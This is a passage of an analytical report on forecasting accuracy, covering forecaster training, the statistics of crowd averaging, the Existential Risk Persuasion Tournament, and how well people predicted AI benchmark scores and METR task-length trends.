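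*Developing expert political judgment* covers four years of these experiments. The training took less than an hour and lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Someone who would otherwise score 0.30, the average in the project's first two years, would score 0.27 to 0.28 with training, a small but useful improvement for so little time. Cognitive ability and practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training, so the benefit of training was not limited to the most intelligent participants.

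Trained forecasters also made more predictions on each question, which explains part of their advantage. They seem to have been better at forecasting too, but an organisation that asks for a single five-year forecast and never updates it should expect training to help less.

The researchers asked trained forecasters to record which of the course's principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that only the use of comparison classes significantly predicted accuracy. This fits the results on base-rate sensitivity, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because forecasters chose which principles to apply.

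The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's later tournament, made training optional. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people who completed it were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who didn't, so the average trained person did better than about 66% of the untrained. Some of this difference may be because keener people chose to take the training. The researchers who analysed it also had experimental data, and concluded that the training caused most of the difference.

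The Good Judgment Project also randomly assigned some forecasters to teams whose members could share information and question each other's reasoning. According to Kokotajlo, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, but only about 10% more accurate than the combined forecasts of people working separately. The 10% figure is the fairer measure of what discussion adds, because combining separate forecasts would help even if the forecasters never spoke.

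Teams of ordinary forecasters were about 20% less accurate than prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years, instead of falling back towards the average as people chosen partly for their luck normally would. But the project had both selected these people and given them excellent teammates, so their later success can't show how much was due to their own skill and how much to their teammates.

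*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the tournament data and found that reducing noise played a consistent role in the benefits of training, teamwork and selecting top performers. Noise is random variation in judgement, such as giving an event 60% on Monday and 40% on Tuesday without having learned anything new. Researchers had at first thought superforecasters did well mainly because they overcame cognitive biases, an explanation that Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* calls partly mistaken. A person can become less noisy by following a routine, such as always starting from a base rate, while averaging forecasts reduces noise without changing how anyone thinks.

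### What averaging removes

Suppose a group of people forecast what share of new cars will be electric in five years. Each person's error has one part that everyone shares, called the bias, and another part that varies from person to person. The expected squared error of the group's average is:

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Here b is the shared bias, σ is the standard deviation of the varying part of the errors, n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's varying errors. If ρ is 0, the second term is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the group grows. If ρ is 1, the term stays at σ² however large the group is, because everyone makes the same error.

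The second term comes from adding up the errors. The variance of a sum of n errors has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average.

With a bias of 10 percentage points, a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the expected squared error for fifty people is:

10² + 20² × (1 + 49 × 0.2) / 50 = 100 + 86.4 = 186.4

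The square root, 13.7 points, is the typical error. The same calculation for groups of other sizes gives:

| Number of forecasters | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 points |
| 2 | 18.4 points |
| 5 | 15.6 points |
| 10 | 14.6 points |
| 50 | 13.7 points |
| No limit | 13.4 points |

Averaging five people's forecasts achieves about three-quarters of the error reduction that an unlimited crowd could. Going from fifty people to a million reduces the typical error by only about a quarter of a point. The bias would leave an error of 10 points even if everyone's other errors cancelled out.

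Technology forecasters may share a large bias, because they read the same company announcements and rely on the same past trends. The wind specialists surveyed in 2015 mostly underestimated how much costs would fall, so adding another thousand similar experts to the average would hardly have helped.

Crowds have a better record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

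Averaging can also make probabilities too cautious. If one forecaster knows that the five-minute battery works and another knows that its factory is ready, each might say 70%, although someone who knew both facts would say more. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by extremizing, or moving the combined probability away from 50%. A common formula is:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the average probability and a is a number above 1. Atanasov and Himmelstein set a to 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. The adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of information. If everyone said 70% because they had read the same press release, the adjustment would make their shared mistake worse.

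One way to find people who know something different is to measure how much the crowd's accuracy changes when one person is removed. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer. The twentieth may improve the average more than any of the others, even though she is no more accurate on her own. This measure requires known outcomes, so it can't identify these people in a five-year tournament until the questions resolve.

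### Averaging everyone or a selected few

In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) proposed ranking people by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent judgements, and averaging the judgements of the top five. This compromise between trusting the best forecaster and averaging everyone worked well in a wide range of circumstances, both in simulations and in 90 existing datasets. Averaging everyone did badly when many people in the crowd were poor judges, and relying on one person did badly when it was hard to tell who was best.

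The averaging formula helps explain why five can be enough. If the selected people's varying errors have a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 20, and nothing else changes, the typical error of their average is:

√(10² + 15² × 1.8 / 5) = 13.5 points

This almost matches an unlimited crowd of ordinary forecasters. But if the five think alike, so that their errors correlate at 0.5 instead of 0.2, their typical error rises to 15.3 points, and fifty ordinary forecasters would do better. Reducing the bias helps more. If the five had a correlation of 0.2 and a shared bias of 5 points instead of 10, their typical error would be only 10.3 points, which no number of ordinary forecasters could match.

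*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Including the weaker programs seems to have added more error than averaging could remove.

Selecting good forecasters requires a good sign of ability, and people's ratings of their own expertise don't provide one. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project data. The ratings were very consistent from one set of questions to another, so some people were reliably more confident in their expertise without being any more accurate.

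When a tournament's questions resolve so far in the future that track records come too late, Atanasov and Himmelstein expect agreement with the crowd to be the most useful early sign of accuracy. They expect habits such as updating forecasts to be helpful signs too. But choosing forecasters who agree with the crowd can't remove a bias the crowd shares.

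## Experts, superforecasters, the public and simple rules on the same three-year questions

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate at forecasting the same questions about AI, energy and weapons two to three years ahead. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules. The evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament included real technology forecasts but compared people by profession and track record, not by intelligence.

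### How the tournament worked

The organisers mainly wanted estimates of how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe by 2100, whether from AI, nuclear war, pandemics or something else. Nobody can check those estimates for decades, so they also asked about nearer events. They will eventually compare people's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

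The institute has published two different breakdowns of the 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a post that the institute wrote with Bridget Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The post's figures are almost certainly right, because it also says that 89 superforecasters completed a survey at the start.

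Some of the superforecasters had earned the label in the Good Judgment Project, and the rest had done best in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment Inc. The institute found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on threats to human survival. Eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students.

The experts were also not typical of their professions. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about catastrophes caused by AI, and people who worry about this may also expect AI to improve quickly.

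*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could change their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

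The institute offered prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions and bonuses for persuasive written arguments. It also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. This method, called reciprocal scoring, allows organisers to reward forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) found that forecasters randomly assigned to the method were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes. But reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, and neither can choosing forecasters who agree with the crowd.

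Experts were much more likely than superforecasters to drop out. Another reader of the announcement cites drop-out rates of 51% and 19% respectively, and Williams reports that only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts completed the final survey. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. The experts who finished were probably unusually committed, which is another reason not to treat them as typical.

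### Nearly equal accuracy

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. These 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute expressed accuracy in standard deviations, where 1 is the typical spread between participants. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores are normally distributed, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

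This result makes a large advantage for either group unlikely on questions like these, but one group could still be modestly better. With 89 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 0.3 standard deviations in either direction between equally skilled groups. Luck in which questions resolved first adds more uncertainty.

Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. According to Williams, they were college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered some of the same questions in a survey.

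Intelligence can't explain most of that gap. The correlation between ability and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project was 0.22, so the public would have had to score about eight standard deviations lower on ability tests to fall 1.82 standard deviations behind in accuracy for that reason alone. Even if the correlation were 0.4, the highest of the corrected estimates, they would have had to score between four and five standard deviations lower, which is further behind than any ordinary group of graduates would be.

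Effort and practice with probabilities are more likely causes. The public filled in a survey, while the tournament's participants did research and argued for months. The public's answers about very unlikely events also depended heavily on the wording. According to a reader's summary of the full report, estimates of the risk of human extinction were about a million times lower when respondents had to give odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the participants, but nobody had tested this.

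Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups, because individual errors partly cancel. For forecasts of this kind, hiring several people therefore matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

### Why the simple rules did well

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored the two usual baselines, "no change" and trend extrapolation, on the same questions. Individual forecasters beat neither. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

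Many of the questions favoured these rules. Some were about quantities that change slowly, and others were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. A rule that gives such an event a 0% chance gets a perfect score, which a human can at best tie.

Suppose a forecaster answers 10% on every question of this kind, while the rule answers 0%. Each time nothing happens, the forecaster scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 and the rule scores 0. When the event does happen, the forecaster scores 2 × 0.90² = 1.62 and the rule scores 2. With 30 quiet questions and one surprise, the totals are:

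forecaster: 30 × 0.02 + 1.62 = 2.22

rule: 30 × 0 + 2 = 2.00

The rule wins, but with a second surprise the totals would have been 3.84 and 4.00, and the forecaster would have won. The ranking of people and rules can therefore depend on one or two events in a set of about 30.

Different questions would have changed the result. On a milestone such as the first AI system to win gold at a mathematics competition, "no change" means that no system wins, so the rule gets the worst possible score in the year that one does. The tournament shows that "no change" and "the trend continues" are good starting points across a mixed set of questions, but not how well they do on the technologies that are changing fastest.

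### AI arrived early and climate technology late

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three of these were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

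The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The Brier scores simplify the original questions by reducing each to two outcomes, the one that occurred and everything else.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 1.72 | 1.13 |
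| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.64 | 1.17 |

The experts did better on all four questions, but answering 50% each time would have scored 0.50 and beaten both groups on every one.

The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that DeepMind's AI systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, which earned silver, and 35 in 2025, which earned gold. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes that the 2024 score was one point short of gold, and that AI went from complete inability to gold within two years. With one more point in 2024, AI would have reached gold a year earlier, and both groups' forecasts would have looked even worse.

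Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected direct-air-capture plants to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, and experts expected 600,000. The plants removed about 10,000 tonnes, so the forecasts were about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

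The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI, which improved quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. A group that was just more optimistic about technology would produce the same pattern without knowing more about any of it. The overall scores were nearly equal, perhaps partly because such opposite errors cancelled out.

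### How much the surprises prove

The experts scored better on the olympiad question, with 1.67 against the superforecasters' 1.91, but a single outcome is too little evidence to rank the two groups. If AI had not won gold, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, with 2 × 0.023² = 0.001 against the experts' 2 × 0.086² = 0.015. Over many questions like this one, a forecast of 2.3% gets a better average score than a forecast of 8.6% as long as fewer than about one in 18 of the events occur. One question isn't enough to tell whether the true rate is one in 10 or one in 40.

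The outcome was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the other (8.6 to 2.3). Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now give the experts' figure a probability of about 79%. That is a reason to lean towards it, but outcomes often favour the wrong forecast by this much.

Four surprises look far more convincing. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening could be found by multiplying their probabilities. It would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts', a ratio of about 65 to 1.

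But the four results weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise scores on all of them. In the extreme case, enough progress to win olympiad gold by 2025 would also guarantee the three benchmark results. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal alone, and the ratio would fall back to 3.7 to 1. The real ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65 to 1, and nobody knows where, because we have only one history of AI progress to examine.

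So the experts probably made better AI forecasts in 2022. The evidence isn't strong enough to expect that experts will also be better at forecasting the next technology, and the hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts are evidence against it.

### Why both groups underestimated AI

Superforecasters may have relied too much on AI's history of disappointments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, wrote afterwards that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier letdowns. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the median superforecaster also expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but a leak in 2023 suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million.

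Forecasts of spending fit this explanation too. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' figures for yearly growth in spending on AI training range from 6% to 11%, and the experts' from 6% to 20%. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, used 34% to 91%. Over five years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.7, while growth of 34% a year multiplies it by 4.3.

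However, these forecasters sometimes departed from the historical record when they saw a reason to. For natural pandemics, Williams reports that teams usually calculated a base rate of about 0.3% a year for a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implies a chance of at least 20% by 2100. But the median superforecaster gave 3.6% and the median domain expert 8.1%, because they thought modern medicine had reduced the danger. With AI, they may have known of a reason to depart from the record but not believed it.

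Forecasts also depend on which base rate people choose, because the history of AI promises suggests caution while that of AI test scores suggests rapid improvement. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that since computers had surpassed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that people took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and now describes the prediction as too conservative. This example is weak evidence, because people remember a lucky extrapolation and forget the others, but it shows that a forecaster could have used past cases and still expected fast progress.

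A second possible cause is a lack of knowledge of the field. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. If he was right, the tournament provides little evidence of how well researchers who build AI systems would have done.

If knowledge helped, one would expect the experts to give higher probabilities, as they did. Yet the full report, as McCluskey quotes it, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of benchmark scores in 2030. Perhaps the experts were less certain about progress, rather than expecting it to be much faster, and so gave high scores in the short run a higher probability. Their ties to people worried about AI could also have raised their forecasts, regardless of technical knowledge. On hydrogen,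 experts made large errors despite knowing the field, and were further off than superforecasters.

The remaining possibility is that the forecasters were unlucky. If the four AI outcomes were almost perfectly linked, the superforecasters' forecasts implied about a 1 in 43 chance of what happened, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 12. The tournament covered several fields, so a surprise of that size in one of them wouldn't be strange. But the more independent the outcomes were, the harder it is to blame luck, especially for the superforecasters. It seems most likely that AI did progress unusually fast and that the superforecasters were also too sure it wouldn't.

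### Short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-term forecasts deserve trust. The groups disagreed a great deal in those forecasts. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

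This is a weak test. Accuracy on 38 questions, several of them closely related, depends a lot on luck, which weakens any correlation. Being good at forecasting the price of hydrogen in 2024 may also have little to do with judging the risk of extinction by 2100. The result doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless for choosing five-year forecasters, because five years is much closer to the period tested than 2100 is.

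Discussion did not settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite the payments for persuasive arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

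Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. If these participants are right, the failure to persuade may be due more to slow written exchanges than to the people involved.

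### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next group of questions resolves about eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether people who forecast accurately two or three years ahead are also accurate five to eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median domain expert 9%, but the institute lists only five domain experts who answered.

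Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Hydrogen costs and carbon capture appear again. If both have caught up with the forecasts by then, the forecasters of 2022 were mostly wrong about timing, but if hydrogen still costs $7.50, they were wrong about the technology itself.

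## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and what happened

Forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. Informed people forecasting a year ahead have often come within a few percentage points, but one crowd forecasting almost four years ahead was off by more than 40 points. These forecasts had precise questions and published outcomes, but most covered only a year or two, and nobody tested the forecasters' intelligence.

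### A contest that started in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. They gave probabilities for the best score any AI system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which the 2022 tournament also used. The third tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could classify images subtly altered to mislead them.

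The best MATH score was then 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but their forecast turned out to be far too low. He gives the 2023 result in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The 2025 figure comes from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus.

| Deadline | Median forecast in 2021 | Best MATH score |
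|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% (already by January) |

The 2022 result was outside the forecasters' 90% interval, and so was the MMLU result, where they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. Their interval for MATH in 2025 ran from about 40% to 60%. Hypermind's website limited the width of intervals, which explains some of this overconfidence but not the low medians. The video forecast was slightly too low (73.0%, against a result of 75.3%), and the forecast for altered images was too high (70.4%, against 66.6%).

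Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety used different software without those limits, but the score AI reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The surprising 2022 score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical writing, which Google published on the day the question resolved. Steinhardt puts the previous record at 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 was wrong by too much for the exact deadline to matter.

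### Forecasting one year ahead

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. They came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, he first extended the past trend, which he put at 2.9 percentage points a month (it was closer to 2.7), and got a score of 85%. But scores on other language benchmarks had often jumped at first and then risen more slowly, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%.

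He then listed ways to improve Minerva. It produced many answers to each problem and chose the most common one, so a better way of choosing would raise the score. Further training would probably help too. He estimated that these changes would add about 21 points, which again gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would publish any significant progress. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because Metaculus users expected 74%.

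For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla, from DeepMind, held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at science and mathematics, which made up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model that combined their strengths would gain:

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

That would give 74.2%, already above the 72.5% that Hypermind's forecasters expected for a year later. By October 2022 another Google model, Flan-PaLM, had scored 75.2%.

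| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt median | 73% | 82% |
| Steinhardt interval | 55% to 90% (80% interval) | 77% to 89% (50% interval) |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind had done worst. He placed the 2022 tournament's experts third and its superforecasters fourth, but their questions had not yet resolved, so he had to compare their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Two results are too few to show whether Metaculus or Steinhardt forecast better. The only large error was Hypermind's, of 14 points on MMLU, and Steinhardt thought Hypermind's narrower MATH forecast was better than his own.

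Steinhardt's improvement is more informative than the ranking. In 2021 he expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did, but a year later he was among the most accurate forecasters. He had presumably not become more intelligent, but he had seen how wrong he was and now worked through the question formally instead of relying on an impression.

His reasoning was also mostly right. He later attributed the gain on MATH mainly to a larger, better-trained model and to training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had listed most of these possibilities but had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

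People can update their Metaculus forecasts until a question closes, so a final median may reflect results that are already public. The median for MMLU in June 2023, in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, was 86.6%. This was almost exactly right, but GPT-4's score had been public for months by the deadline. The equivalent median for MATH, in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, was 76.3%, which was too high. In July 2022, the site's users expected a MATH score of 88% by June 2025, which was too low, since the record had passed that by January 2025.

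### Whether the errors always go the same way

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested whether forecasters systematically underestimate AI. He took 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 and found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. Outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles if forecasts are unbiased, and cluster near the top if forecasters are too cautious.

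He found no overall bias across the 69 questions. When he divided them by subject, he found that benchmark scores had risen faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown more slowly. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain that. The claim that AI progress beats expectations therefore holds only for benchmarks in this sample.

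Prieto doubts that all the other measures were relevant. One covered supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and another counted papers published in six months, which depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that resolved within a year and those that took about two years, but that range is too narrow to show much about five-year forecasts.

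Benchmark forecasts may be too low partly because of how researchers design the tests. A new benchmark is useful only if current models fail much of it, so scores usually start low. The record also can't fall, even if later models do worse. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. An unexpected breakthrough can therefore cause a much larger error than an unexpected year of slow progress.

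### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 421 responses. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and as a group they expected rapid progress.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
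|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert. The starting scores include results from o3, an OpenAI model that some respondents may not have taken into account. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of "no change" would have been off by 30. That is a good result, although "no change" is an easy baseline to beat when scores are known to be rising quickly.

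Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise by 16 points, but it rose by 9. Some had argued that AI companies were working hard to improve their scores on this test, and that scores often rise quickly once models can solve about half of a benchmark. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and thinks the overestimate may be partly due to bad luck.

The forecasts for Cybench erred in the opposite direction. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these could suggest that their models were dangerous. Anyone forecasting the best published score has to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

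A different crowd was much too optimistic about FrontierMath. Early in 2025, 15 Metaculus users gave a median forecast of 65.7% for the best score by the same deadline, with half their probability between 52% and 78.5% (Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 2024). AI Digest's respondents gave a median of 40%, which was almost exactly right. The Metaculus group was small, but its error shows that people who follow AI closely don't always underestimate its progress.

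Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the survey gives no reason to trust one group more than the other about the next year's scores.

### A panel that answers new questions every month

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, a panel in which AI researchers, industry leaders, economists and policy specialists answer the same questions as superforecasters and members of the public. The panel will run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results.

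Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median forecast can therefore hide very different views. The institute also had to correct its account of an early question, which asked panellists to predict how people would later judge AI's progress rather than how much progress AI would make. Benchmark questions are easier to interpret because a published score settles them.

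In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

The difference is only about three problems. A reader of the institute's results pointed out that the set contained just 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would mean about two. If the 15 were a random sample of similar problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly have solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

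The experts' forecasts were still too low on the question the institute asked, because it resolves on the best score, which later results can only raise. A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious about 2030 and expected a score of at least 60%. When the question resolves, the institute can check whether they also did better on other subjects.

### Extending the trend in task length

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this a "time horizon", but this report uses "task length" to avoid confusion with a forecast's horizon. The measure seems better suited to long-range forecasting than a percentage score because it has no maximum.

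Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a task length of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. A forecaster extending an exponential trend would calculate its task length as:

1 hour × 2^(346 / doubling time in days)

The answer depends heavily on which past models the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time. METR's January 2026 figures give 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The trend from 2019 gives about seven months (207 days in the first row below).

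| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours |

The measured value was about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 97 days. The 89-day trend comes closest, but METR estimated it using models released during 2025, so nobody could have used it in February 2025. A forecaster who used the long-run trend would have predicted 3.2 hours, just over a quarter of the measured value. One who suspected that progress had recently sped up could have done better, but would have had only a few models as evidence.

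METR's measurements are also uncertain. In January 2026 it re-estimated the figures with a new set of tasks, and in March it corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months and describes a big jump at the start of 2026, but calls the measurement of that jump unreliable. METR says it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks.

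Over five years, small disagreements about the growth rate lead to very different forecasts. If task length starts at 12 hours, after five years it reaches about 5,400 hours (nearly three years of full-time work) if it doubles every 207 days, and about 18 million hours (9,000 years of work) if it doubles every 89 days. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about five after one year and more than 3,000 after five. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts have the same problem when the price history is short.

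People who knew the data well have also been too cautious. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR writes that the predictions she made in mid-January about software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The median forecasts for the end of 2026, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were between 3 and 3.5 hours. AI had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May. The question has not yet resolved, but even the highest median will be too low unless progress almost stops for the rest of the year or METR revises its figures downwards.

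### What a benchmark score leaves out

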